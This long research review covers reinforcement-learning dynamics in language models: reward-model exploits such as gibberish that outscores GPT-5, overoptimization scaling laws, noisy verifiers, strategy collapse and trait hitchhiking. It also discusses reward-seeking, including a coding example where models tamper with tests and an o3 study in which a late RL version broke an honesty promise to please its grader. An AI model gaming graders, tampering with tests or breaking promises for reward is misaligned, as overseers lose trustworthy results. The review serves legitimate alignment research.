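The constant κη measures how fast a training recipe learns. The formula follows if each answer's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, as in the replicator equation. Average reward then rises at a rate proportional to the average of reward times advantage. GRPO's advantage is (r − mean)/σ_R, so that average is σ_R²/σ_R = σ_R.

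On a pass/fail problem with a success rate of ρ, the standard deviation of the reward is √(ρ(1−ρ)). A problem that starts at a success rate of 1% reaches 50% after a time of 1.4/(κη) and 100% after 2.9/(κη). A problem with no successes has a standard deviation of zero, so it never starts to improve.

Average reward therefore levels off at the starting model's pass@k. If 70 of 100 training problems have at least one success among k samples, the predicted ceiling is 0.70. This ceiling is approximate because learning to solve one problem can make another solvable, as happened with the rare early successes in Qu's experiment on combined string operations.

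Reflection fitted κη on a single run, then used measurements taken before RL to predict the gains of each part of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains (about 62% of variance explained), compared with 0.46 (about 21%) for the pass@k ceiling alone.

The baseline is weak because it estimates how far reward could rise but not how quickly. A sigmoid fitted to the first part of each run would be a stronger baseline, although it could not make a forecast before training began. A high correlation also does not guarantee that the predicted gains are the right size, since predictions that were all double the actual gains would correlate just as well. All the runs came from one company's work, so other recipes would need at least a new value of κη.

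If progress depends on the spread of rewards, compute is wasted on problems that the model always solves or always fails. Reflection filtered out such problems before its main run and added harder software tasks when the run was 83% complete. The model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 35% shortly before that change to 41% at the end. The training campaign used 10,500 GPUs over four weeks, or at most about 7 million GPU-hours, roughly 70 times the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. Reflection saw no sign of a plateau, which does not contradict the sigmoid law because that law assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. It is unclear how much of the late improvement came from additional compute and how much from the new tasks.

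## How much of a flawed reward do ordinary training runs find?

Unlike a pass rate, which has a maximum of 1, a reward model (the network that scores answers in training from human feedback) has no obvious maximum. It can score any string of text, and its highest score may go to a string that nobody would write. Training runs normally sample only fluent answers, so they could finish far below the maximum without anyone noticing.

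### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for high scores outside natural language. Their main target was a Llama-based reward model from the Skywork series that ranked first on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2. They trained a policy with standard GRPO and no KL penalty, but applied a fixed substitution to its tokens before the reward model scored them. Fluent answers therefore reached the reward model as nonsense, and GRPO explored different kinds of nonsense. The table gives mean scores on 100 prompts for two types of substitution and two reward models.

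| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish found by GRPO, first substitution | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish found by GRPO, second substitution | 43.8 | 14.8 |

Random tokens score badly, so the reward models do not favor nonsense in general. With the second substitution, the Llama-based model gave the policy's answers an average score of −18.2 before training, and GRPO raised that average by 62 points. One of the resulting "stories" consisted of repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages.

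Engineers usually train reward models so that a lead of x points means odds of e^x to 1 that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Taken literally, a 26-point lead over GPT-5 means odds of about 200 billion to 1 that people prefer the gibberish.

A region with much higher scores therefore exists, and ordinary GRPO updates can reach it, but a policy that starts from fluent text rarely samples it. Suppose a starting model produced such gibberish with a probability of e^(−1000). No realistic run would sample it even once. A policy that always produced it would have a KL divergence of 1,000 from the starting model, so with a penalty weight of 0.001, its penalized score would still be 42.8. A policy that wrote like GPT-5 would then be at least 25 points below the optimum of the penalized objective.

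These scores are lower bounds on each reward model's maximum. The first search ended 10 points below the second on the Llama-based model but did better on the Qwen-based model. Zhang and colleagues also limited answers to 2,048 tokens. In the first search, the score rose from about 7 to over 30 when they included the last 256 tokens, so other lengths might allow higher scores.

### What ordinary policies reach

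GPT-5's answers are an imperfect stand-in for those of a policy trained on the same reward model. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary policies on a Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-8B, but they used different prompts, so the scores are not comparable. They compared GRPO with a variant that uses only the rank of each answer's reward within its group, with evenly spaced advantages from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst.

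The variant reached higher reward than GRPO on summarization and chat tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, it matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100. GRPO had therefore missed some reward that it could have gained without producing gibberish. But the variant's advantage values produce larger gradients, so a higher learning rate might have given GRPO part of the same gain.

Reward models also have flaws within readable text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of finding them, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One was ordinary RL, run for three times as many steps as gave the best results. The other trained an adversarial policy, rewarding it for answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. The table shows how often human judges disagreed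 with the target reward model's preference for the resulting answer.

| Target reward model | Ordinary RL, run too long | Adversarial policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

The adversarial policy found a different flaw in each model. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. In a related experiment with a simulated judge, the ordinary policy often still wrote good answers, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

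The comparison shows that ordinary training misses many flaws. It doesn't measure how much reward ordinary training misses, because the adversarial policy was optimized for disagreement between reward models instead of the highest score. Some of the 18–24% may also reflect ordinary ranking errors that the policy had not learned to exploit.

Other reward models are much easier to exploit. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used GRPO to train policies against process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution. With one model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Rephrasing the answers without changing their mathematics removed about 43% of the gain over the starting policy, so style accounted for much of the gain. With another, the reward reached 1.0 as the policy collapsed onto a narrow set of answers. Ordinary GRPO can therefore reach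 the maximum of a flawed reward when the exploit is easy enough to find.

### Overoptimization curves

A run does not need to get anywhere near the maximum to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimized the proxies with PPO or best-of-n. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score's gain R follows:

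best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The PPO curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. With best-of-n, the gain is gone at twice the peak distance.

The proxy score kept rising after the gold score peaked, so the policy with the highest gold score had not reached the proxy's maximum. A run can therefore optimize the proxy too strongly for its designers' purposes and still be far from the proxy's maximum.

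PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize. The two methods looked more alike in plots of the gold score against the proxy score. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, making the gold score level off sooner without improving it at a given KL divergence. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

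*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the PPO formula also fits methods like DPO, so overoptimization does not require a separate reward model.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed. As the reward, they used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With a KL weight of 0.01, the gold score no longer declined during 3,000 PPO steps. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which greatly reduced performance. The five models shared a pretrained network and training data, though, so a stronger search might find errors common to all of them.

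Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the data contain M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most:

σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

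The first term in the minimum limits any optimizer. The second term is new and reflects the limited information that comparisons carry about which responses are best. Because of this limit, a stronger optimizer cannot achieve higher true quality beyond a certain KL divergence. With p = 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second limit by only 37%.

In experiments over that range, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score for the smallest proxy. But ln M explained 99.0%, so this result hardly distinguishes the two. The square root fit significantly better for larger proxies trained on error-free labels. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and reweighted samples, not policies trained with RL.

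### Which errors attract probability

Overoptimization curves combine all of a reward's errors into one trend. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed individual errors under exact policy gradient with one prompt. As in the work of Lin and colleagues, the logit of an answer y is a weighted sum of its features, φ(y). During training, the logit changes at the rate:

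π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

The sum covers all other answers z, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how similar their features are to those of y. The first term is close to zero for a rare answer, whatever its reward, so a rare answer can gain much probability only if more common answers with similar features also earn high rewards. This could explain why ordinary runs exaggerate formatting but do not find isolated strings of gibberish.

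The effect of an error therefore depends on the starting policy as well as the reward.

| Error in the reward | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer that is already fairly common scores too high | Harmful: the policy moves toward it or stalls near it |
| A very improbable answer has the wrong score | Negligible in a run of limited length |
| An answer has the wrong score, but one below the starting average | Negligible, unless it is the best answer |
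| A common, mediocre answer scores too low | Can help the policy find a better answer sooner |

Shang and colleagues prove that if a flawed reward differs from the true reward only on answers that start out improbable enough, training on either one produces nearly the same policy up to a chosen time T. If the features have length 1, the two rewards differ by at most 2, and the policies may differ by at most one percentage point in the frequency of any behavior, the bound requires the affected answers to start with a total probability below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for T = 1 and 2 × 10⁻²⁴ for T = 5. This is very cautious. In the coding example, tampering starts with a probability of 10⁻⁴, well above both limits, but stays rare for millions of time units.

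The beneficial reward errors remove plateaus, during which a common, mediocre answer slows the learning of a rare, better one. Scoring the mediocre answer too low saves training time, and the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability approaches zero.

A plateau can also delay reward hacking. In the coding example, the honest solution is the mediocre answer and tampering scores highest. Tampering becomes the most common answer after 6.6 million time units, but it would take only about 9,000 if the tests gave honest solutions the same mean reward as careless ones, 0.3. Reliably rewarding honest work can therefore keep a run of limited length from settling on a hack that would earn more.

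Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once. If the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could make it learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it satisfied both could teach it both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so initial success rates do not fully determine the outcome.

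The theory was less successful at predicting which of 13 reward models would produce the best policy. Ignoring errors on low-scoring answers usually improved the predictions, but giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) gives a clearer example of the starting policy's influence. It compares two versions of a model that were trained with RL on scores from the same judge, a separate language model that graded answers to science questions against a rubric. Before RL, one version had learned by imitating answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubric, and the other had learned from feedback on its own answers. After 600 RL steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first version's answers for language such as claims to have met the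 requirements, compared with 1.7% of the second's.

When the judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the first version's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The first version, which exploited the flaw, had earned less of the original reward than the second, which mostly answered the questions, so frequent hacking is not in itself evidence that a policy is close to the maximum.

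### When a checker makes mistakes

Automatic checkers can also reward wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO with a checker that makes random mistakes. They define J as the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If q is the policy's probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward, then in the simplest case:

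dq/dt = −η · (J/σ) · q²(1−q)²

Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At J = 0, training has no systematic direction. Without a KL penalty, the size of J affects how fast the policy moves but not where it ends up. If a KL penalty stops the policy partway, the size of J also affects where it ends up, but a negative J still leaves it worse than the reference.

Rad and colleagues tested this on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each result is the average of five runs of 1,410 steps.

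| Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. The runs were too short to confirm that noisy and perfect checkers lead to the same final accuracy. The two rows with J = 0.3 differ partly because GRPO divides by σ. On a problem with a 12.8% success rate, σ is 0.19 when the checker rejects 70% of correct answers and 0.44 when it accepts 70% of wrong ones. Learning is therefore initially about 2.3 times faster with the first checker.

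The rule assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. In the coding example, 60% of honest solutions pass at the start, compared with about 30% of all other answers, so J is about +0.3. But tampering always passes, so J becomes negative once tampering makes up more than 43% of the dishonest and careless answers. A positive J at the start therefore does not guarantee that training will end well.

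In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO lowered accuracy even though J was positive at the start. Before RL, the checker accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, although only 30.5% were correct. These figures and the reported share of hacked answers imply that the checker accepted nearly all correct answers and 56% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between those two rates, was about +0.44. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

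Each run sampled just 320 answers and came within 0.6 percentage points of the maximum reward. This hack was easy to find because, before RL began, 39% of the model's answers were wrong but passed the check. Correct answers, which also passed, were less common.

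## Which policy does training choose when several earn the same reward?

The faulty checker in that last experiment gave correct answers and many wrong ones the same reward. A policy that wrote only correct answers would have scored about as well as the one that training produced, so reward alone doesn't explain why training produced the policy it did. Such ties are common. With a pass/fail reward, every program that passes earns 1, whatever its method or style. Many policies therefore usually share the maximum reward, and the starting policy, the update rule and chance determine which of them a run approaches.

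### How the starting policy breaks a tie

Suppose a model has three approaches to a geometry problem. It uses algebra in 30% of its answers, coordinates in 20% and checking every case in 50%. Algebra and coordinates always succeed and earn a reward of 1, while checking every case always fails and earns 0, so any mixture of algebra and coordinates is optimal.

With a KL penalty, the only optimum is the starting policy reweighted by reward. Algebra and coordinates earn the same reward, so they keep their starting ratio of 3 to 2. Checking cases earns less, so its share approaches zero as the penalty's weight β does, and the optimum approaches 60% algebra and 40% coordinates.

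Plain policy gradient without a penalty changes the ratio. The two strategies have equal advantages, but algebra is more common, so its logit rises faster and its lead grows. The next table compares the two at the same accuracy, assuming exact gradients and a separate logit for each strategy.

| Correct answers | Policy gradient, no penalty: algebra / coordinates | KL-penalized optimum: algebra / coordinates |
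|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 30% / 20% | 30% / 20% |
| 99% | 82% / 17% | 59% / 40% |
| 99.99% | 97.4% / 2.5% | 60% / 40% |

The unpenalized policy almost stops using coordinates, although this earns no extra reward. Natural policy gradient would keep the ratio at 3 to 2 even without a penalty, because its logit updates do not depend on how common a strategy is. Two optimizers can therefore start from the same policy and reach the same reward, yet produce policies that behave differently.

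Cheng and colleagues extend this result to new problems. In their theoretical model, the policy first picks a strategy and then writes an answer. Each strategy's support on a new problem is the number of training problems where it works, weighted by how similar those problems are to the new one. They prove that as the KL penalty approaches zero, the policy keeps only the strategies with the most support, in their original proportions. With no penalty, the policy keeps only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

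This can make a model worse at problems it used to solve. If all the training problems resembled the geometry problem, the model would stop checking cases on similar new problems too. On those that only checking cases can solve, its success rate would fall from 50% to zero. The effect also depends on the starting model. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

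In the same theoretical model, supervised training keeps only the strategies that appear in the demonstrations, whereas RL reinforces every strategy that works. In the experiments, Gemma's scores fell on all the tasks outside mathematics after supervised training on solutions written by a Qwen model. The theory assumes that the network's features stay fixed and that the training problems' features are independent of each other, so it can only approximate what happens in a real network.

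Qwen's number of approaches per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66 during RL, which fits the theory. It fell on all six benchmarks, and most on the programming ones. In one programming problem, the starting model's 16 answers used three approaches, while all 16 answers from the RL model compared neighboring values found by binary search. But the count includes approaches that fail, so it could also fall because the model learned to avoid those. Counting only the approaches that lead to correct answers would better test whether training discards strategies that earn full reward.

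### Near-ties and chance

The 3-to-2 ratio in the geometry example persists under a weak penalty only because both strategies earn exactly the same reward. Suppose instead that algebra succeeds 99% of the time and coordinates 100%. The penalized optimum then multiplies the odds of coordinates relative to algebra by exp(0.01/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is 1.1, and algebra remains more common. With β = 0.001, it is 22,000, and coordinates make up over 99.99% of answers. A KL penalty therefore preserves variety only among strategies whose rewards differ by less than about β.

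Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of this point for KL penalties and a related divergence. They also prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on a single strategy. They count two answers as the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both respond similarly to updates on other answers. On MATH-500, strategies defined this way roughly matched the solution methods a language model identified.

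Huang and colleagues also observed a more damaging kind of collapse, in which accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. It occurred in Qwen and Phi models under five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty. Their explanation is that one strategy may be enough for one problem but not for a whole benchmark, so a model that keeps losing strategies eventually cannot sustain its accuracy.

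To prevent this, they prompted the model with several solution methods for each problem and added a term that kept training from favoring any one method. Accuracy exceeded the baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. A separate language model suggested the methods, so some of the gain may come from the methods it supplied and not from preserving the trained model's own. Collapse can also be far from complete in a shorter run, since the Qwen model trained by Cheng and colleagues still averaged more than two approaches per problem.

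If two equally good strategies start out equally common, random sampling decides between them. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, simulated this in July 2026 with two equally rewarded actions and one worse action, using RLOO updates. The good action sampled more often in the first few batches tended to become more probable than the other, so runs from the same starting point ended with different policies. The differences were larger with small batches and a high learning rate.

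*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions about itself, scored each answer from 0 to 9, and trained on those scores with GRPO. The 60 runs differed in their random seeds and in which of two scoring prompts they used. All of them ended up somewhat different; one model wrote about its love for the universe, and another wrote strings of hyphenated words. These runs show how far small early differences can grow. But because the model set its own reward, the runs were soon optimizing different things, so they don't show how training chooses among policies that earn the same fixed reward.

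### Traits that spread by association

A trait can also become more common because it tends to occur in answers that earn reward for another reason. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

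Here T is the average level of the trait and s is its level in a particular answer. The weight ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The first term, called selection, is positive if the update favors answers with more of the trait. The second, called transmission, covers changes in s for the same answer. It is zero if the trait depends only on the text, as formatting does.

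Suppose a model uses bullet points in 40% of its answers. Those answers are correct 70% of the time and the others 50%, and the reward depends only on correctness. One update makes every correct answer 1.10 times as likely and every wrong answer about 0.86 times as likely. Answers with bullet points therefore become 1.029 times as likely overall, and their share rises from 40% to 41.1%, even though the reward ignores bullet points.

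How far the trait spreads again depends on the optimizer. With a vanishing KL penalty, the model ends up giving only the starting policy's correct answers, in their original proportions. Of every 100 starting answers, 28 are correct with bullet points and 30 are correct without them, so bullet points level off at 48%. Without a penalty, plain policy gradient with a separate logit for each kind of answer would also make bullet points more common at first, but it would eventually eliminate them because correct answers without them start out slightly more likely.

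Soubki and colleagues first tested the Price equation on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. A hidden quality determined the reward, and a trait that did not affect the reward was correlated with that quality. Under GRPO, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The equation reproduced these changes exactly, as it must, because it follows from the definitions of its terms. Whether those terms can be estimated well from samples of a language model's answers is a harder question.

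They tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure how strongly the model followed suggestions, they gave it 512 new questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and recorded how often the model's answer changed to match when the suggestion changed.

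After training on suggestions that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The estimated selection terms closely matched the measured changes over 100 updates. In a separate experiment on the network's internal features, the team trained only the layers above the one it measured, which kept the transmission term at zero.

The arithmetic experiment is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the bullet points, because the habit of following suggestions causes some of the reward. A model that would otherwise guess among four options doubles its success rate by following a suggestion that is right half the time, even though following suggestions is not part of the reward function. Training also fell short of the maximum here, since always following such suggestions earns an average of 0.5 and doing the arithmetic correctly earns 1.

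The Price equation can't forecast a run by itself, because calculating ω requires the model from after the update. Reflection's forecasts use only measurements from before RL. They approximate the change in a behavior's log-weight in each batch as κη · π · Ā, where π is the share of answers that contain the behavior, Ā is their average advantage and κη is the same learning constant as before. A behavior in 20% of answers with an average advantage of 0.1 initially gains as much log-weight as one in 1% of answers with an average advantage of 2. Reflection found that the model's behavior before RL helped predict which alignment-related behaviors it would show afterward, but that their frequency could change dramatically. The forecasts it tested were about parts of the reward, so they are not direct evidence about traits that earn no reward.

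### Does training on reward make reward the goal?

Two policies can also behave identically during training for different reasons. One might write working code because it pursues working code, and another because it expects a grader to reward working code. If the grader rewards exactly what the designers want, neither policy earns more reward than the other.

Geodesic modeled this with three patterns of reasoning. One usually fails at the task, and the other two succeed equally often in training, but only one of those two still does the task in new situations. As with algebra and coordinates, whichever successful pattern is more common at the start takes over. The reward curves are identical in every case, so they don't show which pattern took over.

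*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. Turner argues that policy-gradient training will probably not produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not involve reward.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reinforce a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the computations that led to those actions, and these concern trash and cans. The robot may later learn that the button triggers reinforcement. But it has no existing tendency to seek reinforcement, and pressing the button would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to clean up. A robot that cares about clearing trash would therefore have a reason not to press it.

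Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making fitness their main goal.

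Turner also argues that convergence theorems don't show that a real agent will learn an optimal policy. The theorems guarantee one only if the agent explores enough, and a real agent never tries most of the actions available to it. The slow convergence and missing samples in practical RL support this point, so it is unsafe to assume that a trained policy takes every opportunity for reward, including opportunities to tamper with the reward itself.

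This argument is stronger against the idea that RL must produce reward optimizers than against the idea that it can. The essay covers model-free methods such as PPO, which do not learn an explicit model of their environment. Turner acknowledged not having analyzed how pretraining on text changes the starting point. A language model already has concepts of rewards and graders before RL begins. If reasoning that mentions them leads to success, training can reinforce it.

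When language models began to exploit flawed tests, some readers took this as evidence against the essay. Turner replied that people use "reward hacking" to describe two different behaviors. In specification gaming, a model satisfies the test in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. In reward optimization, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake. Turner argues that nearly all observed hacking is specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had been led step by step toward tampering rewrote its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

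Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of what language models learn in pretraining, but still predicts that standard RL will not produce it spontaneously. A hack alone doesn't show that a model is optimizing for reward. The model may hard-code outputs because training reinforced that habit, because it is trying to please the user with a passing test, or because it wants the reward.

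### A trained network that learns for itself

A second objection is that a network can work differently from the algorithm that trained it. For example, a network trained with PPO might plan, even though PPO itself does not. Critics of Turner's essay illustrate the difference with a choice between two levers, one of which usually gives a reward. If a simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, it will keep doing so after the reward moves to the right lever, until further training changes its parameters.

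A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. If it sees its past rewards as inputs and the better lever changes many times during training, it can learn to switch levers after a run of failures, and it can still do this once its parameters are fixed. For example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the better lever has just changed, and failure is nine times as likely after a change, the fourth failure in a row makes a change more likely than not. A network that approximates this calculation is using its experience to pursue reward, although the algorithm that trained it only reinforced past actions.

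Model-free training appears able to produce planning in more complex settings. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent agents to find food and survive in simulated landscapes. The agents learned to explore in a structured way, remember several features of each food patch, and implicitly plan their movements.

An agent can plan without pursuing reward itself. A foraging agent, for example, may plan its route to food without representing the number that its training algorithm received. The two-lever network observes its reward directly, whereas a language model usually does not observe its score. The objection therefore shows that model-free training can produce a reward-pursuing policy, but not how often it does so in practice.

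Aiming at reward is also different from obtaining it, as the coding example shows.

| Policy | Scores near the maximum? | Aims at reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes honest code that passes 98% of the time | Yes | No |
| Tampers out of a habit that training reinforced | Yes | No |
| Reasons about what the grader checks and is right | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons about what the grader checks and is wrong | No | Yes |

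The first three policies earn similar rewards but may respond differently when the task changes. Suppose the documentation for the coding task begins to mention a command that marks every test as passed. A policy that aims at reward might use the command on its first attempt. One that writes honest code out of habit might ignore it until a rare sample includes it and training reinforces it. A policy that reasons about reward could therefore find a strategy that would otherwise take many samples to discover, but its earlier scores would not be enough to predict this.

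### When training might favor reward-seeking

When two kinds of policy can reach the same reward, training may settle on the one that spreads faster before the other catches up. *Physics of RL* models this mathematically by dividing a policy's attempts into those where it reasons about how to obtain reward and those where it relies on skills specific to the task. Either type can eventually reach perfect performance, but they may differ in how often they succeed at first, how fast they improve with practice, and how well that improvement transfers to other tasks.

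With a single task, training selects reward-seeking if it starts out more successful than the task-specific skill and that skill improves slowly. It can also select reward-seeking when the two start out equally successful, if reward-seeking improves much faster. Otherwise the task-specific skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, and training no longer favors reward-seeking.

Training on more tasks can let reward-seeking take over even if it starts out rare. Each task reinforces reward-seeking only a little when it is rare, but these effects add up if they transfer between tasks. In the simplest case, where reward-seeking transfers fully and task-specific skills do not transfer, 100 tasks reinforce it 100 times as fast as one. A tendency that starts out ten times rarer then needs about ten times as many tasks to take over in the same time. *Physics of RL* found a similar relationship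 in simulations, where the required number of tasks grew roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the alternatives. Both assumptions could be false. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the model includes no penalty for reasoning about reward, which would be wasteful if it only led the policy to use skills it already had. The commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers widely without being a form of reward-seeking. More varied training might therefore favor general problem-solving skills instead.

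Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It provides measurable quantities for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it across several RL pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across environments when the amount of compute is the same. Reward-seeking could be one of these strategies, but whether it has an advantage in a particular training run has to be measured.

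Training might select other motives as strongly as reward-seeking. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* holds that a pattern of reasoning becomes more common to the extent that the behavior it causes leads to its selection, but that its final frequency also depends on how likely it was beforehand. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as just one of a family of motives that fit this description about equally well, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. On this view, even strong evidence that training favors such motives would not show which one it produces.

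### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

To tell a policy that aims at reward from one that does the task, an experiment has to separate what the grader rewards from what the designers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believed about their graders:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
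3. They gave both copies a task in which the model had promised to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking its promise.
4. They measured how much more often the first copy broke the promise.

A model that ignores graders should follow the leadership's preference or behave the same way in both cases. The team put the information in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt or recognize it as a test. In some trials with stated preferences, models openly reasoned that they should side with users because that would earn reward in the test.

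The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in an RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any of the documents, so the large difference comes mainly from how honest it became when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This honesty is weak evidence that it valued being honest, since the honesty disappeared when it believed the opposite about the grader.

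Alternatively, later versions may just be better at absorbing information from documents. Højmark and colleagues partly addressed this with 14 coding evaluations, in which the documents described harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader on average when its preference conflicted with another authority's, but the results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have affected both comparisons.

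Training that rewards hacking had a similar effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to exploit tests shifted by 86. Learning to hack may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, not only to the tests it learned to exploit.

These results do not directly contradict Turner's prediction, because the two works define reward-seeking differently. Turner asks whether an agent would give up the task to get reward, while Højmark and colleagues ask whether a model's beliefs about the grader change what it does. They count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants the grader's approval only as a means to something else. The late version of o3 broke its promise in order to complete a task, so the experiment did not test whether it would give up the task for reward.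 The experiment does undermine the broader idea that a policy trained on reward will be indifferent to what its grader rewards.

The late version also acted on false beliefs, so breaking its promise may not have earned it any reward. The results are therefore evidence about what the model was aiming at, but they don't show how close it came to the maximum reward.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL with automatically checked rewards. It found that RL did not make the model side more with the grader. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in both the network and the training, so the two studies cannot show which difference explains the results. They do make it unlikely that RL on checkable tasks always makes a model seek reward, regardless of the amount of training.

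## What do reward-hacking rates say about optimizer strength?

Judging an optimizer's strength from a model's reward-hacking rate also requires knowing what training rewarded, how often the model sampled the hack, and whether the rate was still changing when training stopped. Suppose tampering with the tests always earns full reward and honest work sometimes fails. A policy that maximized reward would tamper every time, so a model that tampers in only 2% of its runs would be far from the maximum, but the rate alone wouldn't show that the algorithm that trained it was weak.

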